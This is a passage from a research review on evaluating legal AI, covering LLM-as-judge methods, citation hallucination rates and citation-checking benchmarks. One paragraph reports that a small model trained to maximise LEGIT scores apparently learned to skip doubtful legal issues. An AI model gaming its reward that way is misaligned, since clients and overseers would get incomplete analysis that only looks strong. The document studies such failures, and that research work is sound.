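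The judge receives a contract, a question and an answer. It doesn't need a reference answer. It splits the answer into "legal data points", which are self-contained pieces of information, and labels each one. A point with a factual error is *incorrect*. A true point that doesn't help answer the question is *irrelevant*. A point that is both true and relevant is *correct*. The judge then adds any important point that the answer left out and labels it *missing*. The scores follow from the counts:

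$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}} \qquad P = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{irrelevant}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{missing}}$$

Relevance is the F1 of P and R. In one example, the question was "What are the payment terms?" The answer correctly said that the terms depend on a schedule in the statement of services and that invoices are due 45 days after receipt. It also said that an order form might set other terms, which the judge labelled irrelevant. It left out that the supplier could suspend services for late payment. Correctness is therefore 2/2, or 1. P and R are both 2/3, so relevance is 0.67.

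False statements lower only the correctness score. The deposit answer makes three correct points and two incorrect ones, and omits one (the real deadline), so it scores 0.60 for correctness but 0.86 for relevance. A firm that looked only at relevance would think it was a good answer.

Enguehard and colleagues compared LeMAJ's scores with lawyers' ratings on two sets of contract questions: Robin AI's own set of roughly 1,000 questions and answers, and 170 answers from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests. Models rarely got the LegalBench questions wrong, so the team wrote 20 of the 170 answers by hand to be wholly or partly incorrect. The table gives the correlation with the lawyers' ratings.

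| Score | Correctness, own contracts | Correctness, LegalBench | Relevance, own contracts | Relevance, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

LeMAJ beat the older scores in every column, even though they had reference answers and it did not. Still, three of its four correlations are low. Enguehard and colleagues note that more than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct, so a few disagreements can change the correlation a lot. They also report that LeMAJ's correctness score, after rounding, matched the lawyers' score 95% of the time on the team's own contracts and 88% of the time on LegalBench. However, a judge that called every answer correct would match the lawyers about as often.

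One of the judges was Claude Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model trained on examples of lawyers' labels. It matched the lawyers' labels 82% of the time but never labeled a point "incorrect". The lawyers had found 24 incorrect points among 2,144. A reviewer most needs to find these points, but they are so rare that a judge can miss all of them with little effect on its accuracy.

The method also helped two legal experts agree on whether answers were correct. Rating 150 LegalBench answers, they agreed 77% of the time on a five-point scale and 88% of the time when they labelled the data points instead. They agreed less often on relevance, and the method hardly changed that (53% and 54%).

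### LEGIT

DeCE and LeMAJ treat an answer as a flat list of points, but legal issues depend on one another. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a family claiming on an accident insurance policy after a death. The insurer must pay if the death was an insured accident. It was an insured accident if it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external may depend on whether the person choked or died of an existing illness.

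To build the LEGIT dataset, Lee and colleagues had a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turn 24,406 Korean district court judgments into trees like this. The claim is at the root, and each issue below it records what a party argued and what the court decided. The model under test sees only the facts and the claim. It has to predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. A judge model then checks, for each issue, whether the explanation covers it and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. If there are *N* issues below the root, the score out of 10 is:

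$$5 \times [\text{order correct}] + 2 \times \frac{\text{issues covered}}{N} + 3 \times \frac{\text{issues correct}}{N}$$

In a simplified version of the insurance case with four issues (insured accident, sudden, fortuitous, external), suppose an answer predicts the right order, covers three issues and gets two of them right. It scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8, but the same reasoning with the wrong order would score 3. The reasoning needs its own points because a model can predict an outcome for reasons a lawyer wouldn't accept. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found this with European human rights cases.

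Seven licensed Korean lawyers, split into two groups, graded the same 44 answers, which involved 300 issues. Agreement between the groups was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. For LLM judges from OpenAI and Google, alpha with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74. Smaller open models agreed less with the lawyers, with an alpha of 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Lee and colleagues also compared LEGIT with judges that read the whole judgment and gave one grade from 0 to 10. Judges agreed with one another more when they used the tree. The study didn't test ROUGE or BERTScore.

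The alpha of 0.87 is much higher than the 0.10 for the law students who rated insurance clauses, but the tasks were different. The Korean lawyers were given the list of issues and only had to judge whether an answer dealt with each one correctly. They might have agreed less if they had drawn up the list themselves. Lee and colleagues also left out cases where the judge has discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering.

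The LLM judge that was examined in detail was usually too lenient when it disagreed with the lawyers. It gave credit for a legal concept that was similar but not identical to the one in the judgment.

LEGIT also doesn't grade citations. Lee and colleagues found that the judgments cite at least 25 different Supreme Court decisions for the same rule, but each judgment cites only one or two of them. Marking an answer wrong for citing one of the others would have been unfair. However, an answer that cites a fabricated case could still get full marks.

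When Lee and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding high LEGIT scores, it got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues. They think it learned to avoid the doubtful ones. This is a drawback in practice because doubtful issues are often the ones the other side will raise.

### The Polish exam

In the studies above, LLM judges graded one small point at a time. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge with a broader marking scheme, and the judge did very badly. Three models took the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber (called the National Board of Appeal in the paper's title), which decides disputes over public contracts. Applicants must already be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters.

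The models took the exam after the human candidates, under the same time limits. The team hadn't seen the questions and submitted the output without corrections. Unlike the human candidates, all three models could search statutes and past rulings.

The first part had 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 got 74% right and Bielik 70%. Claude got 40% because usage limits let it answer only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. The examining committee had expected more than 90% from anyone who could look up the law.

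In the second part, candidates had two hours to write a judgment in an invented case. To pass, they needed 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official committee marked the three judgments. Karp and colleagues then gave them to GPT-4o with the committee's marking criteria and an answer key.

| Model | Use of legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
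|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The three draft judgments at first seemed sound even to the committee, but it failed all of them, and each also contained errors serious enough to disqualify it. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal. Claude's cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1's was the most convincing, but it misidentified the legal issue and relied on rulings that had little to do with the case.

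GPT-4o would have passed all of them, and its scores differed by only 5 points, while the committee's differed by 29. GPT-4o's and the committee's total scores for GPT-4.1 differed by 51 points, of which 28 came from legal provisions and 22 from the analysis of the facts. On language and style, their scores differed by only one point for both GPT-4.1 and Claude.

Karp and colleagues conclude that factual correctness averaged 72% across the models, while legal reasoning was below 40%. The 72% can't be the committee's mark for factual analysis, which was only 5, 8 and 4 points out of 30. It is much closer to the scores on the multiple-choice test. The committee's marks for the substance of the written judgments averaged about 21% (19.3 points out of 90), so "below 40%" if anything understates how poorly the models did.

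The comparison covered one case, three drafts and one judge model. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, because the law on exam secrecy ruled out a blind test. Its members said the drafts were so poor that this made no difference. Bias could hardly explain a 77-point gap on Bielik's draft, and the marking scheme probably matters more. GPT-4o had to give a score from 0 to 30 for "legal provisions", whereas a DeCE-style judge would have had to assess whether the draft applied each article correctly.

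### Newer judges

The models in the Polish study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer LLM judges have done better in some tests. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers the humans considered wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they considered right, often because an answer was true but not specific enough. This task was easier than marking a judgment because each question came with an official answer and the relevant documents. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who didn't need legal expertise to compare GPT-4o's answers with the official ones.

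*LexRubric* (2026) reports high agreement on individual rubric items between three legal experts and a Qwen-family model used as a judge. The experts graded 50 tasks for about $221, so a developer can afford to repeat this kind of check.

*BenGER*, the test of German legal reasoning, examined whether a language model judge could replace a human reviewer. The method leaves out one reviewer at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining reviewers about as well as the missing person did. A judge passes if it does so for at least half of the reviewers. Only two of the six judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed on solutions written by people. A second comparison used the expert who created the task as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini again passed on human-written solutions but scored zero on solutions written by language models.

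That last result matters most here because developers want to use LLM judges to grade other models. A judge that grades students' exam scripts well may still be unreliable on a chatbot's answers.

### Whether a judge shares the errors of the model it grades

Models learn from much of the same text. If a mistaken version of a rule is common online, the model that writes an answer may repeat it and the model that grades the answer may accept it. This could explain *BenGER*'s result, but there are other possible explanations. For example, models' mistakes may be less obvious than students' mistakes.

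Simple favouritism doesn't explain the Polish result, because GPT-4o gave its highest score to Claude rather than OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, and it overrated the Polish model by even more. It seems to have missed legal errors whichever model made them. The judge in the LexFlip experiment was similarly lenient towards sentences with a reversed legal meaning.

Developers usually try to reduce the risk by using a different model as the judge. Yu and colleagues used Claude to grade five models from other developers. Enguehard and colleagues used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the answers and a later version to grade them, which is a much weaker safeguard because the two versions are closely related.

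Another approach is to use several judges. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, has three models from different developers grade each essay and takes the median. It cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The median protects against one unusually harsh or lenient judge, but not against two judges that apply the same wrong rule.

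Agreement among judges can be misleading. *LexRubric* ranked 18 models with its Qwen judge and got similar rankings from GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5. The ranking is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's biases, but all four judges could still be missing the same errors. To find out, a developer needs to have lawyers pick out answers they know are wrong, then count how many the judge passes.

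### Working without a good reference answer

An LLM judge has to know the law unless it has a reference answer, in which case it mostly has to compare two texts. Enguehard and colleagues cite research by Krumdick and others that found LLM judges much less accurate without good references, especially on questions the judge itself couldn't answer. Their own results fit this, since without references, correctness scores from DeepEval, an off-the-shelf set of LLM judges, correlated at 0.08 with the lawyers' ratings on Robin AI's contracts and 0.02 on LegalBench.

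LeMAJ did better without references, but it always had the contract, which contained everything it needed to check. The answer to a legal research question could depend on any statute or case in the jurisdiction, including a case decided last week. LeMAJ's results on contracts are therefore not good evidence that a judge can grade legal research without a reference.

A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had a median recall close to 1 on DeCE but a median precision of only about 0.42. DeCE counts a statement as unsupported if it isn't in the reference answer, even if it is good law, so low precision is a reason to check an answer more closely but doesn't prove that it is wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest accepting any case that establishes the same rule, provided it is still good law in the right jurisdiction, and having a person review authorities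 that keep appearing in models' answers and add the valid ones to the reference.

### Questions on which experts disagree

A legal answer sometimes has no single right grade. The highest and lowest grades that *BenGER*'s human reviewers gave the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 raw points. In Yu and colleagues' study, only one expert graded each answer, so the data can't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

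*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at where such disagreements arise. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. Where the marking rules covered both the result and the quality of the reasoning, all 29 largely agreed. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner, the three humans split between two coherent ways of marking, and the LLM judges overwhelmingly sided with the majority.

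A developer who chooses the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts will therefore tend to get one that follows the majority. That is fine for settled questions, but on an open question the judge may mark down an answer that a competent examiner would accept, and its consistency will make the grade look more certain than it is.

The rubric can deal with some of this disagreement. If lawyers disagree because the law is unsettled, a criterion can require the answer to say so and describe both positions. *GPBam* tells its judges to give credit for a different solution if it is legally sound, although the judge must then know enough law to recognise one. If examiners agree on the law but differ on how many points to deduct for an omission, the developer can write a rule for it, as the Thai results suggest. If neither approach works, it is better to report both grades than to average them,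 since grades of 3 and 9 out of 10 average to a 6 that neither examiner would have given.

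## Real cases cited for things they do not say

A document filed in a US court quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, a 2003 decision, for the statement "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The case exists and the citation gives the correct volume, court and year, but those words do not appear in the opinion. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) uses the filing to show why such errors are hard to catch. The quoted idea resembles principles the court did discuss in its series of *Zubulake* opinions, so a lawyer who half remembered them might well accept the quotation.

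The filing misrepresented a real case. A fabricated citation, like those in *Mata v. Avianca*, refers to a case that no court decided. A clerk can catch most fabricated citations by searching for them in a database such as Westlaw or CourtListener. The same search would find *Zubulake* but would not show that the filing misrepresented it.

A database search can mislead even as a test for fabricated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, looked up 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, mostly because those citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A failed search is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that someone invented the case.

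*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a checker should examine whether an authority justifies the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) published in 2026 mostly test whether a case exists and whether it supports the proposition, but leave out whether it is still good law or binds the court.

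### How often models invent cases

Researchers often call any false or unsupported output a "hallucination", which doesn't distinguish fabricated citations from misstatements of real cases. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues used the term this way in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), which tested models on questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the hallucination rates from that study as 58% for ChatGPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2.

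Those hallucination rates were probably too low on one task, which asked models to state a case's main holding from its citation and year. An answer counted as hallucinated if it conflicted with a second answer from the same model, so a model that made the same mistake twice would pass. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these answers against Westlaw. Of the 115 that had originally been labeled sound, only 42 were.

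Liu and colleagues also measured how fabrication has changed over time. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default free version, the one a person without a lawyer would probably use. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the team checked them all in CourtListener and Westlaw.

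A citation counted as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the volume number belonged to different cases. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The fabrication rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is too large to plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.001).

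It isn't clear why the rate rose. Obscure cases are harder to remember, but obscurity doesn't seem to explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rate of fabrication. The cases it cited had a median as low as 105 later citations each, while GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, with a median of more than 500. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives the reader more to check. The experiment didn't count real cases cited for the wrong proposition, so the total error rates must be higher.

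Models do far worse when they have to name specific cases from memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) drew nearly 24,000 test items from 1,000 US court opinions and tested 21 models on them without any search tool. One task gave models a legal question based on an opinion and asked them to list the cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 6.80 out of 100. When the prompt included some of the citations and asked for the rest, it scored 6.35, and no model scored higher.

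These scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. A model got no credit for a relevant case that the court hadn't cited, and most answers had a limit of 400 tokens, which left little room for a long list. A more worrying result is that, for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers on the recall tasks still named a specific case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues then told three open models not to guess. The share of low-scoring answers that named a case fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but barely changed for Mistral 7B. The instruction made some models invent fewer cases, but the share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

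Models scored higher when asked whether a citation they had been shown was correct, but this doesn't prove they are good at checking citations. The small Mistral 7B came first on the task of verifying a cited case with 96.07, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.37, which suggests that high scores on the task depend on something other than knowledge of the cases.

Case law seems harder for models to recall than legislation. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked every statute and precedent mentioned in models' exam answers and found errors in 66.9% of precedent mentions but only 14.8% of statute mentions. Adding the relevant legislation to the prompt lowered the error rate for every model.

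### How search leads to the wrong support

In retrieval-augmented generation, the search typically turns the question and each stored passage into vectors and fetches the closest passages. As with BERTScore, closeness depends heavily on subject and vocabulary. An opinion that allows a claim and an opinion that rejects it can discuss the same statute in nearly the same words, so the search may return either one. If the passage doesn't support the answer but the model treats the shared subject as support, it attaches a real citation to a proposition the case doesn't contain.

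Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, documented this in commercial products. In a preregistered study, they tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, on more than 200 legal questions they had written. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. LawNext's *In redo of its study, Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates* (2024) reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. LawNext gives Westlaw's longer answers as one reason for the difference.

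Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) explains that these percentages combine answers that got the law wrong with answers that got it right but cited a source that didn't support it. They therefore don't show how often the tools misrepresented a source. The questions were also deliberately difficult. Some concerned recent changes in the law or points on which the federal circuits disagree, and others contained a false premise.

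LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* quotes two errors that show how a shared topic can lead a tool to cite a source that does not support its answer. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns a criminal defendant's mistake of fact, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. It also presented the rule in *Arturo D.* as good law, citing the decision that had overruled that rule. That decision must have discussed the rule at length, so a search by topic would naturally find it.

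Sometimes the cited source didn't exist. Magesh and colleagues found that the Westlaw tool had invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules to support a claim about deadlines. A Supreme Court decision on a related deadline supported the opposite conclusion.

Lawyers have reported similar trouble in practice. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tools answered, roughly, that the state's courts were split, and cited a case as allowing the defence on certain conditions. When the lawyer read the case, it didn't say that.

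The 17–33% range is now mainly of historical interest. Thomson Reuters replied at the time that its internal tests showed lower rates, according to TaxProf Blog. Both companies have since replaced or extended their products, with Lexis releasing Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw releasing CoCounsel in August 2025. Researchers still repeat the old figures, as in *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), but those figures don't cover the newer tools. Errors have not disappeared, however, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court found errors in April 2026 in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

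### Checking a citation against the page

If models make these errors when they write, another model might catch them afterwards. Verma tested 14 model configurations on this task, using about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and about 750 from legal briefs. All were to cases that the writer offered as direct support for a statement of law. Verma assumed that the original citations were correct and then damaged copies of them in three ways:

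- replacing the cited case with one from an unrelated document
- replacing it with another case cited earlier in the same document (court opinions only)
- keeping the case but changing the page number in the pinpoint citation.

The model under test received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation named no page. It had to answer yes or no and give a reason. The table shows results for seven of the configurations on court opinions. The first three numeric columns give recall, the share of damaged citations that the model flagged. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of correct citations that it flagged.

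| Model | Unrelated case | Case from same document | Wrong page | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% |
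| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

Across all 14 configurations and both kinds of document, models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases but only 74–93% of substitutes taken from the same document. They caught 37–61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to notice, but didn't test this.

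GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also rejected about a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest correct citations and caught the fewest wrong pages. Much of the difference between models seems to be how readily they reject a citation. Extended reasoning, where the model works through the problem before answering, was more useful. It helped GPT-5.4 catch more errors while rejecting fewer correct citations, though the model still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

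In one of these misses, an appeals court had quoted page 364 of an earlier case, about bonds for a Trump casino, for the proposition that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number to 371, a page that describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something very similar to the proposition. In roughly two-thirds of the misses that Verma examined, the model's explanation likewise described supporting language that wasn't on the page.

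Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation. When GPT-5 missed the error in these examples, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of those missed errors if it allowed for the brackets and ellipses lawyers use to adapt quotations.

### A stricter prompt

Verma then added instructions to the prompt telling the model to confirm that any quoted words appeared on the page, decide whether the page supported the specific claim and not just the topic, and say that the page "expressly states" something only if it did. The new prompt also included an example of a related but wrong page.

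With the prompt, every configuration caught more wrong pages, and recall rose by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and by 7 to 36 on briefs. False positives also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical but not more selective.

The prompt's effect varied by model. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose by 18.7 points, but its false positive rate rose by 24.5 points, which outweighs the gain. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose by 15 points and its false positive rate by only one. It became better at telling good citations from bad ones, though it still caught only 51.5% of the wrong pages. A firm would have to test a prompt on its own model to know which effect to expect.

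### How far to trust the labels

Changing a page number doesn't always make a citation wrong, because courts often repeat a rule on more than one page. To check, Verma had three legal analysts label 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected labels. On average, they agreed with the expected label 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. All three analysts labelled ten of the citations in each collection, and they were unanimous on nine of the ten from court opinions and eight of the ten from briefs.

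The labels are therefore mostly sound, but perhaps one in seven is open to dispute. If a changed page still supports the proposition, a model that correctly accepts it is marked wrong, so true recall may be somewhat higher than the table shows. The sample is too small to say by how much. One analyst agreed with the expected labels on only 70% of the brief citations. The analysts also had the whole cited opinion, whereas the models saw only the page, so the analysts' agreement with the labels is not a human baseline for the same task.

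A wrong page number is also a milder error than the one in the *Zubulake* filing, because the cited case is the right one and a patient reader will probably find the support a few pages away. Verma's test isolates the ability to distinguish text that supports a proposition from text that is only on the same topic. It doesn't measure how often models would fail to notice that a cited case doesn't support the proposition anywhere.

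Verma came closer to testing this kind of error in a small extra experiment, which replaced the correct case with one that the correct case had distinguished or criticised. Recall was 71–100% for distinguished cases and 68–95% for criticised ones, though neither range is precise because there were fewer than 40 examples of each. These figures suggest that such substitutions are easier to detect than wrong pages, although Verma suggests they may be even harder.

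### Checkers that look cases up

Verma gave the models the page they needed, but a clerk checking a brief has to find it first. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test the whole job. It contains 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain errors. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from real appeal briefs, half of them with planted errors. The other 300 are the model-written holdings from *Large Legal Fictions* that the team had rechecked.

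The errors fall into five types based on real filings. The table gives the share of each type that two models caught when they could search for and read cases.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | An invented volume and reporter | 100% | 100% |
| Name and citation don't match | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson* | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong pinpoint page | Page 514 becomes 511 | 52.8% | 18.9% |
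| Misquotation | "carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | A holding under a statute becomes one under the Eighth Amendment | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The models worked as agents, choosing each step themselves. They could look up a citation, search the web, open an opinion or search within it, and they kept a running record of what they had confirmed. Each had up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors this way, compared with 58.2% when it had only the excerpt. It took an average of 15.3 steps, although the typical excerpt had two citations.

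GPT-5 also raised many false alarms: its precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of the passages it flagged had no error. Claude Code, a coding agent that the team ran with Claude Opus 4.8, had much higher precision, at 76.1%, but caught only 62.8% of the errors. Which is better depends on how much time a reviewer has to check false alarms.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that couldn't be found in the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others by searching elsewhere. It did this partly by finding other opinions that cited the same case.

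GPT-5 scored 52.8% on wrong pages, close to its 55.5% in Verma's test, but the causes differ. The models in Verma's test had the page but misjudged it. Liu and colleagues' agents often couldn't tell where a page began, because free copies of opinions tend to lack the official page numbers. Almost 20% of the opinions the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. A better model would help with the misjudgments in Verma's test, but the agents also need better access to the reports.

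The 83.2% for misrepresented content may overstate GPT-5's ability. About three in five of those items come from the 300 holdings that older models wrote from memory. Many of those holdings are probably wrong in obvious ways, while the errors planted in real briefs change only part of a sentence. The agents did show some practical value by finding more than ten genuine slips in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

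### Why one benchmark gives much better results

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports far higher scores on a benchmark called PARCEL. It covers explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A model is given a full decision of New York's highest court and one such note, and must classify the note as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was the most accurate of seven models, at 0.97 over 3,396 notes, followed by Kimi K2 Thinking at 0.95 and GLM-4.7 at 0.94.

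Newer models don't explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in all three studies:

| Test | What the model received | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|
| PARCEL, all unsupported notes | The full decision and one short note | 90% |
| Verma, wrong page in court opinions | One page and a paragraph | 59% |
| LePhantomCite, misrepresented content | An excerpt and search tools | 60% |
| LePhantomCite, wrong page | An excerpt and search tools | 19% |

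PARCEL is an easier test because the model doesn't have to find the decision or work out which statement the citation is meant to support. It also doesn't have to decide whether one particular page is enough, since support anywhere in the decision counts.

Half of the notes contradict the decision outright. Demir and Canbaz used a language model to write these, for instance by changing "affirmed" to "reversed" or attributing the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. To reject such a note, a model only needs to find the passage that conflicts with it. Another quarter add something the decision never mentions, such as a precedent it doesn't cite or the length of a defendant's sentence. No single passage shows that these notes are wrong, so the model has to use the whole text to determine that the support is missing.

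The models were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. Overall, they accepted as supported 4.3% of the notes that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. The figures were 1.2% and 9.6% for GLM-4.7, and 4.4% and 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Missing support matters more for citation checking, because a misrepresented case often doesn't discuss the point at all. In the *Zubulake* filing, for example, the invented sentence didn't contradict the opinion.

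The top-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, may also have had an advantage, because it extracted the real parentheticals used as examples and appears to have written the test notes. But this can't explain the high scores in general, since two models from other developers scored within three points of it.

All seven models failed on only 8 of the 3,396 notes, so a second checker from another developer could catch many of the errors the first misses.

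Demir and Canbaz read the 27 notes that at least six models got wrong and found that models often relied on what they already knew about the law. One note described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which is that offence, and never describes it. Most models accepted the note, which the benchmark counts as an error.

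Many lawyers would accept it too, since the description of the offence is accurate. But a model that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong, and readers won't be able to tell from the answer. A brief writer can avoid this by citing the statute for the description and the decision only for its ruling.

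## When sound-looking reasoning applies the wrong law or applies it wrongly

A legal answer can cite only real cases and statutes, describe each one accurately, and still give bad advice. It may rely on the law of another state, a statute that the legislature has since changed, or a false statement in the question. It may leave out an exception or use the wrong standard of proof. It may also reach the right result for reasons that don't support it, and the same reasoning may then give the wrong result in another case.

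### One crash, two amounts

Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car crash in Kansas while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain and suffering and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska, where both friends lived, has no cap. Rodgers has since moved to another state, and Parker sues there.

How much Parker gets depends on where Rodgers moved. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts instead ask which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law. South Dakota's supreme court has twice decided that this was the state where both parties lived.

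| Facts | Court in Wyoming | Court in South Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Kansas law, $250,000 | Nebraska law, $750,000 |
| Crash in Nebraska, both live in Kansas | Nebraska law, $750,000 | Kansas law, $250,000 |

On the first set of facts, a memo for the Wyoming court could conclude, "Kansas law governs damages, so Ms Parker can recover $250,000." The correct sentence for South Dakota changes only the state and the amount. Eight of the ten words stay the same, so the Wyoming sentence would have a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 against the South Dakota one. A clerk who looked up the Kansas cap would find that the memo had stated it correctly.

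The case is hypothetical, and the cap in it is no longer law. The Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019 for violating the right to a jury trial. A memo that relied on the cap today would be wrong in either court.

### How judges and models decided it

Klerman and Spamann wrote the case for an experiment with 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018, when Kansas still had the cap. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5. The case had eight versions, which differed in the court, the place of the accident (and with it the parties' home state), and which party seemed more sympathetic. For example, one of the parties was a paramedic in some versions and a drug dealer in others. Each judge had up to 50 minutes to decide one version. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times, for 200 decisions in all.

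| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

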